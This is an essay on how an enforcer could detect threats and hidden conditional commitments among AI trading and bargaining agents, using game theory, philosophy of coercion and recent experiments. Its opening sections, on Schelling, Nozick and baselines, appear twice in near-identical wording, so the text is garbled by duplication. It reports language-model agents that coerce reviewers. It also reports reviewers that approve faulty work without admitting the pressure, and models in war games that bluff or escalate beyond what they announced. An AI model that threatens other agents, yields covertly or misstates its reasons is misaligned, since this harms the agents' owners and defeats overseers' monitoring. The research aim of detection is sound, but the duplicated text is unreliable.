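# Detecting implicit threats and hidden conditional commitments among AI agents

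## What a threat is, and why a successful one leaves little to see

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and firms have begun to let them trade, bargain and manage resources for different owners. When the owners' interests clash, one agent may threaten another to get what it wants. A marketplace, a developer or a government could forbid this. Whoever applies the ban (the enforcer) then needs a way to tell whether an agent has made a threat, even if the agent never stated it or harmed anyone.

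In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) observed that enforcing an agreement requires both an authority that can punish and some way to tell when punishment is due. He was thinking of disarmament, where a cheating government might hide its missiles. An inspector may find hidden missiles, but a threat that works can leave nothing comparable to find, because the threatener gets what it wanted and has no reason to do the harm.

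### Commitments about how to respond

A conditional commitment is a binding rule of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". An agent can take one on by making a promise, by running a program that contains the rule, or through training that instils it. Examples include a money-back guarantee and a plan to ruin any competitor who cuts prices. A threat is a conditional commitment to make another agent, the target, worse off than a baseline unless it does what the threatener wants. The baseline is what the target could have expected if nobody had made a demand.

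Schelling defines a threat as one party's assertion that, if the other does not comply, it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do at that point. For example, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents does not want to strike once management has refused. A threat differs from an ordinary commitment, such as a final offer, in that it fixes how one will react rather than simply what one will do. Schelling calls it "a commitment to a strategy for second move".

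In one of his small games, for example, Column moves first and picks I or II, then Row sees the choice and answers with i or ii. Without a threat, Column picks I, because Row's best answer is then i, which gives Row 1 and Column 2. Row would rather Column picked II, which gives Column only 1. So before play starts, Row binds itself to answer II with i but I with ii, which would leave both players with 0. If Column believes Row is bound, it expects 0 from I and 1 from II, so it picks II.

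Row's rule is a policy, which specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The policy contains an answer to I and an answer to II, but play only ever uses the answer to II. The ruinous answer to I is off-path behaviour, meaning what an agent would do in situations that its partners' compliance keeps from arising. Column picks II to avoid that answer, but an observer would see only Column pick II and Row answer i, just as they would if Column had liked II best from the start.

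Stephen White's *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives an example with the same structure between people. Green threatens to beat up Brown to keep him out of Malibu, and Brown stays out. The beating would be wrong, but Green never carries it out. Schelling adds that a threat large enough to succeed does not have to be carried out, so the only limit on its size is that an enormous threat may be hard to believe. The gravest threats, if credible, may therefore leave the least damage behind.

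Some threats have no commitment behind them. A bluffer only persuades the target that the rule exists, and Schelling counts a fake commitment as enough to move a target who believes in it. Strictly, a bluff falls outside the definition above, though few enforcers would want to allow it. The philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful, and wrongful in a different way, than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source. Bluffs also complicate detection, because an inspector who reads a bluffing agent's entire policy will find no harmful entry in it.

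### The same sentence as threat, offer or warning

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper "Coercion" shaped most later philosophy on the subject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q if P aims to keep Q from some action, P communicates to Q that the action will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive, Q finds this claim credible, and Q refrains partly to avoid the consequence. An outsider might intercept the communication and notice that Q did not act, but would have to infer P's aim, whether Q found the claim credible, and why Q held back. On this account, an attempt counts as coercion only if the target gives way. Some philosophers reject that condition, and an enforcer probably should too, because whether an attempt succeeds may depend only on the target's mood.

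The larger problem is that threats and offers share a form. "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A" describes both a mugging and a sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a drug company with a cure to sell. One can tell threats from offers by taking whichever of the proposal's two outcomes the recipient likes less and comparing it with the baseline, meaning what normally happens. In the robbery, the worse outcome is that the passer-by keeps her purse and gets hurt. People who keep their purses normally do not get hurt, so this is a threat. A travel agent's proposal is an offer because its worse outcome, in which the customer pays nothing and gets no holiday, matches the baseline.

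"Normally" is ambiguous here. Nozick wrote of the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" can mean what one would predict or what one is entitled to. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer relative to what the slave would predict but a threat relative to what he is entitled to, and almost everybody wants to call it a threat. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case, but then a power company that cuts off customers who do not pay is threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer always used a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means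 that the proposer would violate his rights.

The choice of baseline matters to an enforcer even in ordinary dealings. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, which concerns a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A monitor that used last week's terms as the baseline would flag every price rise between two trading agents as a threat. In David Zimmerman's case, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance that will keep him alive. The offer looks better than starving, but the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats. An enforcer who looked only at the job offer would make the opposite error and miss that the employer had already weakened the islander's bargaining position.

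Moral baselines get these cases mostly right, but they require someone to settle what each agent is entitled to. Law and custom have settled much of this between people, but there may be no settled entitlement between two software agents haggling over bandwidth. I expect most honest disputes over alleged threats to be about what each agent was entitled to.

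## What a threat is, and why a successful one leaves little to see

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Firms have begun to let them trade, bargain and manage resources for different owners. When the owners' interests conflict, one agent may get its way by threatening another. A marketplace, a developer or a government could ban such threats, but the enforcer would then need a way to detect a threat even if the agent never stated it and never harmed anyone.

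The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) that enforcing an agreement requires both an authority able to punish and some ability to tell when punishment is due. He had disarmament in mind, where a government might cheat by hiding missiles. An inspector may find those missiles, but a threat that works can leave nothing comparable to find, because the threatener gets what it wanted and has no reason to do the harm.

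### Commitments about how to respond

A conditional commitment is a binding rule of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". An agent can take one on by promising, by running a program that contains the rule, or by being trained to follow it. A money-back guarantee is a conditional commitment, and so is a plan to ruin any competitor who cuts prices. A threat is a conditional commitment to make another agent, the target, worse off than a baseline unless the target does what the threatener wants. The baseline is what the target could have expected if nobody had made a demand.

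Schelling defines a threat as an assertion that one will do something if the other party does not comply, even though one would plainly prefer not to do it at that point. For example, a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents does not want to strike once management has refused. Unlike an ordinary commitment, such as a final offer, which fixes what one will do, a threat fixes how one will react to the other party, and Schelling calls it "a commitment to a strategy for second move".

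In one of his small games, Column moves first and picks I or II, then Row sees the choice and answers with i or ii. Without a threat, Column picks I, because Row's best answer is then i, which gives 1 to Row and 2 to Column. Row would rather Column picked II, which gives Column only 1. So before play starts, Row commits to answering I with ii, which would leave both players with 0, and II with i. If Column believes the commitment is binding, it must choose between 0 and 1, and it picks II.

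Row's rule is a policy, a full specification of what an agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Play uses only one of its two entries. The other, the ruinous answer to I, is off-path behaviour, meaning what an agent would do in situations that its partners' compliance prevents. Column picks II because of this unused entry. An observer would see Column pick II and Row answer i, and would see the same if Column had preferred II from the start.

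Philosophers describe the same structure in threats between people. In Stephen White's *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), Green threatens to beat Brown up to keep him out of Malibu, and Brown stays out. Beating Brown up would be wrong, but Green has not done it and will not do it. Schelling adds that a threat large enough to succeed doesn't have to be carried out, so the only limit on its size is that an enormous threat may be hard to believe. The gravest threats, if credible, may therefore leave the least damage.

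Some threats have no commitment behind them. A bluffer persuades the target that the rule exists, and a target who believes this will act as if it did. Strictly, a bluff falls outside the definition above, though few enforcers would want to ignore it. The philosopher Scott Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from some other source, and wrongful in a different way. Bluffs also matter for detection, because an inspector who reads a bluffing agent's entire policy will find no harmful entry in it.

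### The same sentence as threat, offer or warning

Robert Nozick's 1969 paper "Coercion" set the terms for most later philosophy on the subject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his account, P coerces Q if P aims to keep Q from some action, P communicates a claim that P will attach an unwelcome consequence to it, Q finds the claim credible, and Q refrains partly to avoid the consequence. An outsider might intercept the communication and notice that Q did not act, but would have to infer P's aim, whether Q found the claim credible, and why Q refrained. Nozick's account also makes success part of coercion, so a defied threat is at most an attempt. An enforcer probably should not adopt this requirement, because whether an attempt succeeds may depend only on the target's mood.

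The larger problem is that threats and offers have the same form. "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A" describes both a mugging and a sale, and "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. To tell them apart, one can compare the branch of the proposal that the recipient likes less with the baseline, which is what normally happens. In the robber's proposal, the worse branch is that the passer-by keeps her valuables and gets hurt. This is worse than the baseline, since people who keep their valuables normally don't get hurt, so the proposal is a threat. A travel agent makes an offer because the worse branch, in which the customer pays nothing and gets no holiday, is the same as the baseline.

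Much depends on what "normally" means. Nozick wrote of the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" can mean what one would predict or what one is entitled to. In his best-known case, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what the slave would predict but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him, and almost everybody would call it a threat. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when prediction and entitlement differ. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case, but then a power company that cuts off customers who do not pay is threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, who worked from American legal reasoning, used a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal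 is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate his rights.

The choice of baseline matters to an enforcer even in ordinary dealings. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) sets out Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, which concerns a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A monitor that took last week's terms as the baseline would flag every price rise between two trading agents as a threat. David Zimmerman's case of a destitute islander shows the opposite error. An employer offers the islander a pittance that will keep him alive, which looks like an improvement, but the employer has also been preventing boats from being built. An enforcer who looked only at the job offer would find nothing wrong with it, because the employer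 weakened the islander's bargaining position before making it.

Moral baselines handle these cases fairly well, but they require someone to settle what each agent is entitled to. Law and custom have settled much of this for people. Two software agents haggling over bandwidth may have no settled entitlements, and many honest disputes over alleged threats would probably be disagreements about what each agent is entitled to.

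A warning differs from both a threat and an offer. In Schelling's usage, someone who warns only points out what he would have good reason to do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, but telling him that you will shoot is a threat. Labour law draws a similar line between an employer's threats and its predictions. But if only incentives count, a robber who would enjoy using his knife is just warning his victim, which is a good reason to define threats by the baseline instead. Schelling also noticed that timing matters. If an agent binds itself to punish before telling the target, the binding has already changed its incentives, and the message is in effect a truthful warning. An agent whose developer trained a punishing rule into it months ago could describe that rule accurately and politely. A ban on menacing messages would miss it, because the act worth forbidding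 happened earlier, when the agent acquired the commitment.

### Alice, Bob and a $1,000 transfer

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

Let *p* be the probability, in Bob's estimate, that Alice presses the button if he refuses. Paying leaves him with $9,000, assuming that Alice leaves him alone once she has the money. Refusing leaves him with $10,000 if she holds back and nothing if she does not, so on average with (1 − *p*) × $10,000. Paying is better when

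9,000 > 10,000 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > 0.10.

| What happens | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice holds back | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

The threshold is the demand divided by the damage. If Alice asked for $100, Bob would do better to pay whenever the chance of ruin was above 1%. So a threat can work even if it looks unlikely to be carried out, and the smaller the demand, the fainter the threat can be. This makes detection harder, because a faint threat is also easy to deny.

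Bob has reason to doubt the threat. Once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she needs some form of commitment. If she has one that truly binds her, the threat is worth making whenever she thinks the chance that Bob pays is above one in three, because she stands to win $1,000 and lose $500. Bob's decision also depends on whether he trusts Alice not to press the button once he has paid. If he gives a 5% chance to her pressing it anyway, his threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%. Schelling observes that a threat often works only with a promise attached, and he treats the two as aspects of one tactic.

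Now suppose that Bob pays. Nobody has destroyed anything, the total is still $20,000, and the ledger shows a $1,000 transfer from Bob to Alice, just as it would for a purchase or a repaid debt. If Bob received nothing in return, an enforcer would have a reason to look further, but payers also receive nothing for gifts and legal settlements, and Alice could disguise the payment by selling Bob a worthless report for $1,000. Only the bottom row of the table, where the threat fails and Alice carries it out, leaves unmistakable damage. If 95 out of 100 targets pay and Alice ruins the rest, an enforcer who counts ruined targets finds only the five threats that failed.

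To tell extortion from trade, the essay suggests comparing each agent's conduct with a default option, possibly what the agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Alice would never pay $500 to press the button and ruin Bob if she had no demand to enforce, so her threat leaves him worse off than the default and counts as extortion. The essay admits that the notion of a default is vague. By this test, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is also extortion, at least if a pure egoist would not help, yet hardly anyone objects to such laws.

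### Threats that nobody states

A threat is tacit when nobody states it and the target infers it from reputation, past conduct or a visible policy. Alice can make such a threat in at least three ways.

Alice can rely on her reputation. If she ruined Carol last year and Bob knows it, a polite request for $1,000 is enough. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private citizen can, because it visibly has a reputation to protect for later cases. Relying on reputation usually leaves evidence, because other people must be able to learn what Alice demanded and what followed. The exception is a long relationship between the same two parties, where only Alice's reputation with Bob is at stake and no outsider needs to know anything.

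Alice can also let Bob read or predict her policy. Schelling's human examples include a negotiator with visible instructions that he cannot change, and a man carrying explosives that any attack on him would set off. Software could go further and show its source code. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents able to simulate each other perfectly and finds no obvious solution. Without any messages between them, Alice might give up because she foresees that Bob will never pay, or, just as plausibly, Bob might pay because he foresees that Alice will press the button if he doesn't.

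Finally, Bob may infer a threat himself after learning that Alice has built the button and hearing her mention that money is tight. He may be wrong. If Alice built the button for another purpose and adopted no rule about Bob, she has made no threat, even if he pays her the same $1,000. Schelling remarks that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using a bargaining tactic consciously, intuitively or inadvertently. An enforcer who took Bob's fear as proof of a threat would punish some agents who had made none.

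A threat cannot be completely secret, because a target who never learns of it has no reason to act differently. Schelling's examples are a racketeer who cannot sell protection if he never finds his customer at home, and a kidnapper who cannot collect a ransom if he has no way to contact the family. A potential victim can protect himself by being out of reach, but only if he does so before the other side commits itself.

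Heavy disguise should also weaken a threat. Schelling advises a threatener to tie the threat to visible deeds, leave little room for discretion and make the punishment easy to recognise, because the target will notice any loophole and discount the threat. The arithmetic above suggests that this may hardly matter for small demands, because if a 1% suspicion is enough, Alice can be vague.

A threat can work without reaching the enforcer. Schelling notes that publicity may prevent someone at a conference table from making a threat that cannot stand publicity. A rule that agents bargain only in open channels would apply the same idea. That rule would do little against a threat conveyed by a line of code or a pattern of past moves, which Bob can interpret but the enforcer may not recognise as a message.

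### Why AI agents sharpen the problem

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list coercion and extortion among the ways AI agents with different goals could come into conflict. An attacker might threaten people using private information extracted by AI surveillance, or threaten another AI system with hacking that would restrict its resources. The authors expect that if offensive cyber capabilities grow faster than defensive ones, this kind of conflict could become easier to carry out, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect.

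People who make threats struggle to commit themselves to carrying them out, which is why Schelling spends so many pages on tactics such as burning bridges and staking reputations. Hammond and colleagues think that advanced AI systems may be able to use new kinds of credible commitment and mutual transparency, although they describe many of the existing results as still very much theoretical. They present this as a way to promote peace, since an inability to commit to agreements is a major cause of damaging conflict. But a device that lets Alice make credible promises would also let her make credible threats. They also suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another. If so, one such agent might understand what another would do with very little communication between them, and an enforcer built differently could miss the threat.

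Intent may also be hard to establish. Writing about collusion, they point out that it may be hard to ascribe any intention to simpler AI systems, and that the distinction between explicit and tacit dealings may not hold for agents that communicate in ways very different from ours. Nozick's account of coercion starts from what P aims to do, but a trained agent may have a policy that punishes refusal without having any aim that could be proved.

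An enforcer also cannot simply forbid every conditional commitment to do harm. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can defend an agent against threats, as a refusal to negotiate with terrorists is meant to do, and some defensive commitments are themselves commitments to do harm. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. A failed threat now costs Alice $2,500 instead of $500, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that Bob pays is above about 71%, up from one in three. Bob's commitment would look much like Alice's on inspection, because both are conditional, harmful and, if they work, never carried out.

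### What an enforcer can look at

An enforcer who suspects Alice has four kinds of evidence to work with: messages, observed conduct, the policy itself, and outcomes.

A message that names a demand and a penalty is strong evidence that a threat reached its target, even if the threat is a bluff. But Alice can avoid creating this evidence more easily than any other kind, by any of the methods above.

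Conduct means what the agents do, especially what Alice does when someone refuses her. Since successful threats prevent refusals, the examiner may have to arrange one. In a forced deviation, the examiner makes one agent break the pattern and watches how the others respond. For example, Bob withholds the $1,000 to see whether Alice presses the button. Outside a simulation, Bob could lose everything he has in this test.

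Reading the policy avoids that risk, because the policy contains the off-path response whether or not anyone triggers it. The enforcer needs access to Alice's code or trained model and must be able to interpret it. This method won't detect a bluff, because the policy contains no plan to carry it out. It will also pick up Bob's defensive button, so the enforcer needs a baseline to decide whether Alice or Bob made the threat.

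Outcomes, such as prices, transfers and balances, are usually the easiest to obtain. Outcome-based enforcement means imposing sanctions based on these outcomes, without proof of a threat. The enforcer does not have to establish what Alice intended or what Bob believed, but does have to determine whether her $1,000 came from a threat or an honest sale. A further difficulty in markets is that sellers can arrive at high prices without any threat.

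## Language-model agents that threaten each other in experiments

Messages should be the easiest of these kinds of evidence to judge, at least when the agents use plain language and someone keeps a log. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) created these conditions in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They told language-model agents to coerce other agents, gave them the means to do it, and recorded every message. An enforcer will rarely have evidence this good, so if these transcripts don't settle a question, messages from a real marketplace probably won't either.

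### Threats against a reviewer

In three of the five simulated settings, one agent submits work and another decides whether to approve it. A compliance agent checks a proposed software feature against a data-protection policy, a code reviewer looks for flaws in a release, and a methodology reviewer compares a draft paper with the plan its researchers registered in advance. Every submission contains a fault that should lead a competent reviewer to reject it. In the fourth setting, two assistants negotiate a meeting time as equals, and the fifth tests only persuasion.

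In the coercion runs, the submitting agent (the attacker) was told to use threats and had extra tools it could use against the reviewer or a named person. The reviewer received an alert whenever the attacker filed something against it, so it could see that the attacker could act on its threats. In the baseline runs, the same agent presented its work and accepted the decision. Six models played the attacker and three played the target. The first four settings produced over 52,000 usable transcripts, including runs on persuasion and deception.

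Smith and colleagues estimate the effect of coercion in two ways. One estimate includes only the runs in which the attacker voiced a threat, made no false claims and left its proposal unchanged. The other includes every run in which the attacker was instructed to coerce, whether or not it obeyed. The estimates differ largely because of refusals, which occurred in 95% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's coercion runs.

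| Change in approval rate, in percentage points | Attacker voiced a threat | Attacker had the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Data-protection review | +0.5 (not significant) | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Code review | +30.2 | +13.9 |
| Methodology review | +30.6 | +8.6 |
| All three reviews | +14.96 | +5.72 |

The 14.96 figure probably overstates the threats' effect. It is based on about 20% of the coercion runs but 91% of the baseline runs, and the runs left after filtering may be unusual. Coercion runs also gave the reviewer more chances to approve, because they continued after a rejection, for up to four messages from each side, while baseline runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. Approvals were about 6 points above the baseline even when an attacker had the instruction but never made a threat. Smith and colleagues use the random assignment of instructions to correct for the filtering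 and estimate an effect of 9.5 points per attempted threat. Allowing for the other differences between the runs lowers that estimate to about 6.

Oddly, coercion raised the code reviewer's approvals even though its policy ruled out arguments from urgency or organisational consequences. Coercion had no detectable effect on the data-protection reviewer, whose instructions to interpret its policy reasonably left room for pressure to work.

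In the scheduling task, the attacker got its preferred slot in 53.5% of coercion runs, against 2.7% at baseline, but 44.7% of coercion runs ended with no meeting, which never happened at baseline. If a preferred slot scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5, and a costly one or no meeting 0, the attacker averaged 0.544 under coercion and 0.511 at baseline. Coercion raised the attacker's average score in 9 of the 18 model pairings and lowered it in 7. As the target, Gemma 4 31B gave up the slot in 79% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 13%. A configuration error stopped the coercion runs after 8 messages instead of 12, so some of the runs that ended without a meeting might otherwise have reached a deal.

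An enforcer that saw only the calendar would notice a jump from 2.7% to 53.5%. But agents told to deceive got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and agents told to persuade got it in 36.3%. The enforcer could infer from one-sided deals that something had influenced the targets, but it would need to read the messages to find out whether that was a threat, a lie or an argument.

### What the reviewers gave as their reasons

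Across the three review settings, 943 approvals followed a threat, but 99.7% of them can't be clearly attributed to it. They came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case. An approval at the first reply has no earlier refusal to compare it with, and some reviewers might have approved without a threat, since they approved about 8% of the faulty submissions at baseline. An approval after further argument may be due to the argument. About three approvals fall into neither group.

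Smith and colleagues also found 71 sentences in these approval messages that mention the threats or their costs, but none gives either as a reason to approve.

One explanation is that the threats had no effect and the reviewers approved because of the arguments. Smith and colleagues also offer another, drawn from research on coercion between people and between states. The threat may have led the reviewer to approve, while the argument let it do so without appearing to back down, much as a diplomat who yields to an ultimatum will usually find some merit in the other side's proposal.

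Some of the data suggest that the threats did little. Kimi K2.6 threatened in 98% of its coercion runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet both won approval 18% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in all of their coercion runs and won approval only 13% and 12% of the time. This comparison is weak because the models may also differ in how well they argue. A better comparison is with agents instructed to persuade, which argued without threatening. After the same statistical correction, attempted persuasion raised approval by 16.7 points in the data-protection review, 32.3 in the code review and 10.4 in the methodology review, while attempted coercion changed it by −1.1, 23.5 and 13.6 points, respectively. Coercion did better than persuasion only in the methodology review, by 3.2 points. This comparison is also inconclusive, because more than half of the persuasion runs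 contained false claims, despite an instruction not to fabricate, and an agent that makes threats may argue less.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the argument fixed. The experimenter would take recorded conversations, delete the threats and alerts from a random half, and show both versions to fresh copies of the reviewer, with the same number of turns in each. If the threats did nothing, approval rates should match. If the reviewer is giving in to the threat and using the argument as cover, a threat with an argument should get more approvals than the argument alone, and a threat with no argument should get few. About 420 runs per version, a small number compared with 52,000 transcripts, would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 14%, roughly the average effect in the reviews.

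A difference between the versions could still have another cause, such as the threat making the reviewer read the argument more carefully. So the experimenter should also vary whether the reviewer has to explain its decision to anyone. If the reviewer needs the argument only to justify its decision to others, it should need the argument less when nobody will read its reasons.

Until someone runs this test, an enforcer should not treat a target's silence about a threat as evidence that the threat failed. Under the code reviewer's policy, organisational consequences were not a legitimate reason to change a verdict, so a reviewer that gave in to a threat could not say so without admitting that it had broken the policy. Its approval message would read the same whether or not the threat had changed its verdict. The reviewers also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so there are no working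 notes to compare with their stated reasons, and such notes may be unreliable anyway.

Reviewers were much more open about threats when they rejected than when they approved. In rejections that followed a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had no bearing on their assessment. They never cited the coercion as their reason for rejecting, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its rejections that approving under coercion would be a failure. An enforcer who relied on targets' reports would therefore hear mostly about threats that didn't work.

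If the rule forbids making threats, a logged message that states a demand and a penalty is enough to show a violation, and the enforcer need not show that the message changed anything. The target's reasons become important if the enforcer wants to reverse the approval or compensate someone for it, because it must then show that the threat caused the approval. Those reasons matter even more if the threat was tacit and there is no message to use as evidence. Smith and colleagues did not set out to test tacit threats, since they instructed their attackers to threaten.

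### When agents do something other than what they announced

A message also gives an enforcer only a rough idea of how serious a threat is. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides publicly declared what they intended to do and chose their actual move without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned them values up to 1,000 for analysis, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

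Declared and actual moves matched about 70% of the time overall, and only half the time for Gemini. When Claude's action was below 200 on the scale, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500 it went further than announced in 70% of cases, and above 500 in 60%. At these levels, it almost never did less than it had announced. Payne describes Claude's announcements as minimum bounds on its actions. A monitor that ranked these announcements by how alarming they sounded would have underrated the most dangerous ones.

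GPT-5.2 sometimes made a less extreme move than it had announced. Near the end of one game it announced a move at 350 and made one at 80. On the next turn it announced 725 and chose 725, but the simulation occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and this raised the strike to 1,000. Only GPT-5.2 was told about the accident. An observer who compared its announcements with its moves would have caught the bluff on the first turn, but would have wrongly recorded a broken promise of restraint on the second.

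Opponents had trouble interpreting these gaps too. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude kept going beyond its stated intentions and attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude did this deliberately, but the evidence for intent is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. In the note Payne quotes as support, Claude explains why it escalated beyond the move it expected from its opponent, but does not mention misleading anyone. Opponents could see the pattern in their memory of past moves, even though older moves faded from it, but GPT-5.2 still could not establish whether it was intentional.

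Pressure mostly failed in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, so de-escalation only meant a less aggressive move. These crises therefore did a lot of visible damage, and an enforcer could easily have found the coercion. The games provide less evidence about threats that succeed without visible damage. The announcements in Payne's games were also declarations about the current turn, which need not take the form "if you do X, I will do Y". The percentages for a single model come from a fairly small number of games.

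### Software that looks for threats

No enforcer could read every message between trading agents, so it would want a classifier, a program that sorts exchanges by whether they contain a threat. Language models can already do this to some extent.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses a detection step of this kind for a different purpose. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats target something the owner does not care about. In the paper's example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob leaves a market. Bob can instruct his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and Bob loses nothing if she carries out the threat.

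For this to work, the agent has to recognise the new type of threat. In one design, a language model first decides whether a scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, a second prompt rewrites it as the ordinary threat that Alice would otherwise have made, and a third prompt answers the rewritten version without mentioning surrogate goals. If the first step finds no such threat, the agent answers the original text.

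Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one. They added versions in which the threat is to do something that neither the owner nor the agent minds, and other scenarios in which money might burn although nobody is threatening anyone. An enforcer's test set should contain near misses like these. The three-step design matched the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat about as well as fine-tuning (further training on examples) did, and it had the fewest side effects. Its detection step presumably worked reasonably well, but the main test scored only the agent's final response. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, and a current model would probably recognise stated threats more reliably.

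Surrogate goals would also make some threats hard for an enforcer's classifier to detect. "Leave the market or I will burn $100 of my own money" is a working threat if the other agent's owner has made that agent care about the sender's money, but it sounds like a joke, and nothing in the message reveals the surrogate goal.

Telling threats from offers is harder than spotting hostile wording, because the same sentence can express either. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond, *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers*, which studies how agents reason about the distinction. Smith and colleagues' own transcripts include a borderline case. The Claude models almost never stated a threat in the reviews, but in about a quarter of their coercion runs they used a tool that could count as punitive. They nearly always used it to log a code review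 as blocking the release, which is a routine step in software projects. Smith and colleagues call this ambiguously coercive at most, and an enforcer could not classify it without knowing what the agent would have logged anyway.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, labelled threats across thousands of transcripts. It was instructed to label something a threat only if it at least implied that refusal would lead to a bad outcome for the reviewer or a third party. Mere urgency about deadlines did not count. Human annotators agreed with the model's threat labels 82% of the time, while two people labelling the same transcript agreed with each other only 77% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, those figures correspond to 0.53 and 0.39. So a good part of the disagreement is about what counts as a threat, and a better model would not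 remove it.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate classifier would raise mostly false alarms if threats are rare. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 contains a threat, and a classifier catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of innocent exchanges, which is better than the agreement figures above would suggest. It would flag about 105 innocent exchanges for every threat it caught. The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and nobody knows the true rate of threats among deployed agents.

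| Per million exchanges (hypothetical) | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain a threat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. An enforcer who punished every flagged agent would punish more than a hundred innocent agents for every guilty one. Nearly all of this problem comes from the 1% false-alarm rate, since catching every threat would add only five correct flags.

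A second classifier would help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the exchanges flagged by both would contain a threat. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because two language models are likely to mistake the same blunt but innocent bargaining for threats, especially if their training was similar.

The false-alarm rate might also be much lower than 1%. In the review settings, the grader that Smith and colleagues used flagged no threats in almost 10,900 baseline runs. A true rate much above 0.03% would probably have produced at least one false alarm. At 0.03%, with everything else in the example unchanged, about a quarter of the flags would be correct. But those baseline agents had instructions not to argue with the reviewer, and most conversations ended at the reviewer's first reply. Agents negotiating a contract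 will say harsher things, such as that they will take their business elsewhere, and the false alarms will come from exchanges like that.

The most effective change is to search where threats are more common. If one exchange in 100 contained a threat, about 49% of the original classifier's flags would be correct. If the classifier ran only on exchanges that the target had complained about, and one complaint in five were genuine, about 96% of its flags would be correct, assuming its error rates stayed the same on these more heated exchanges. A human could then reasonably review every flag. But this approach works only if targets complain when they are threatened and mostly don't complain otherwise.

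### The target as a witness

A target that has given in to a threat has several reasons not to report it. Reporting means admitting that it acted for a reason its owner may have forbidden, as the code reviewer's policy did. It may also show other agents that the target gives in to pressure, which invites them to try. The threatener can also demand silence. And if the target gave in to avoid some harm, it has the same reason to stay silent, because reporting the threat could bring that harm about.

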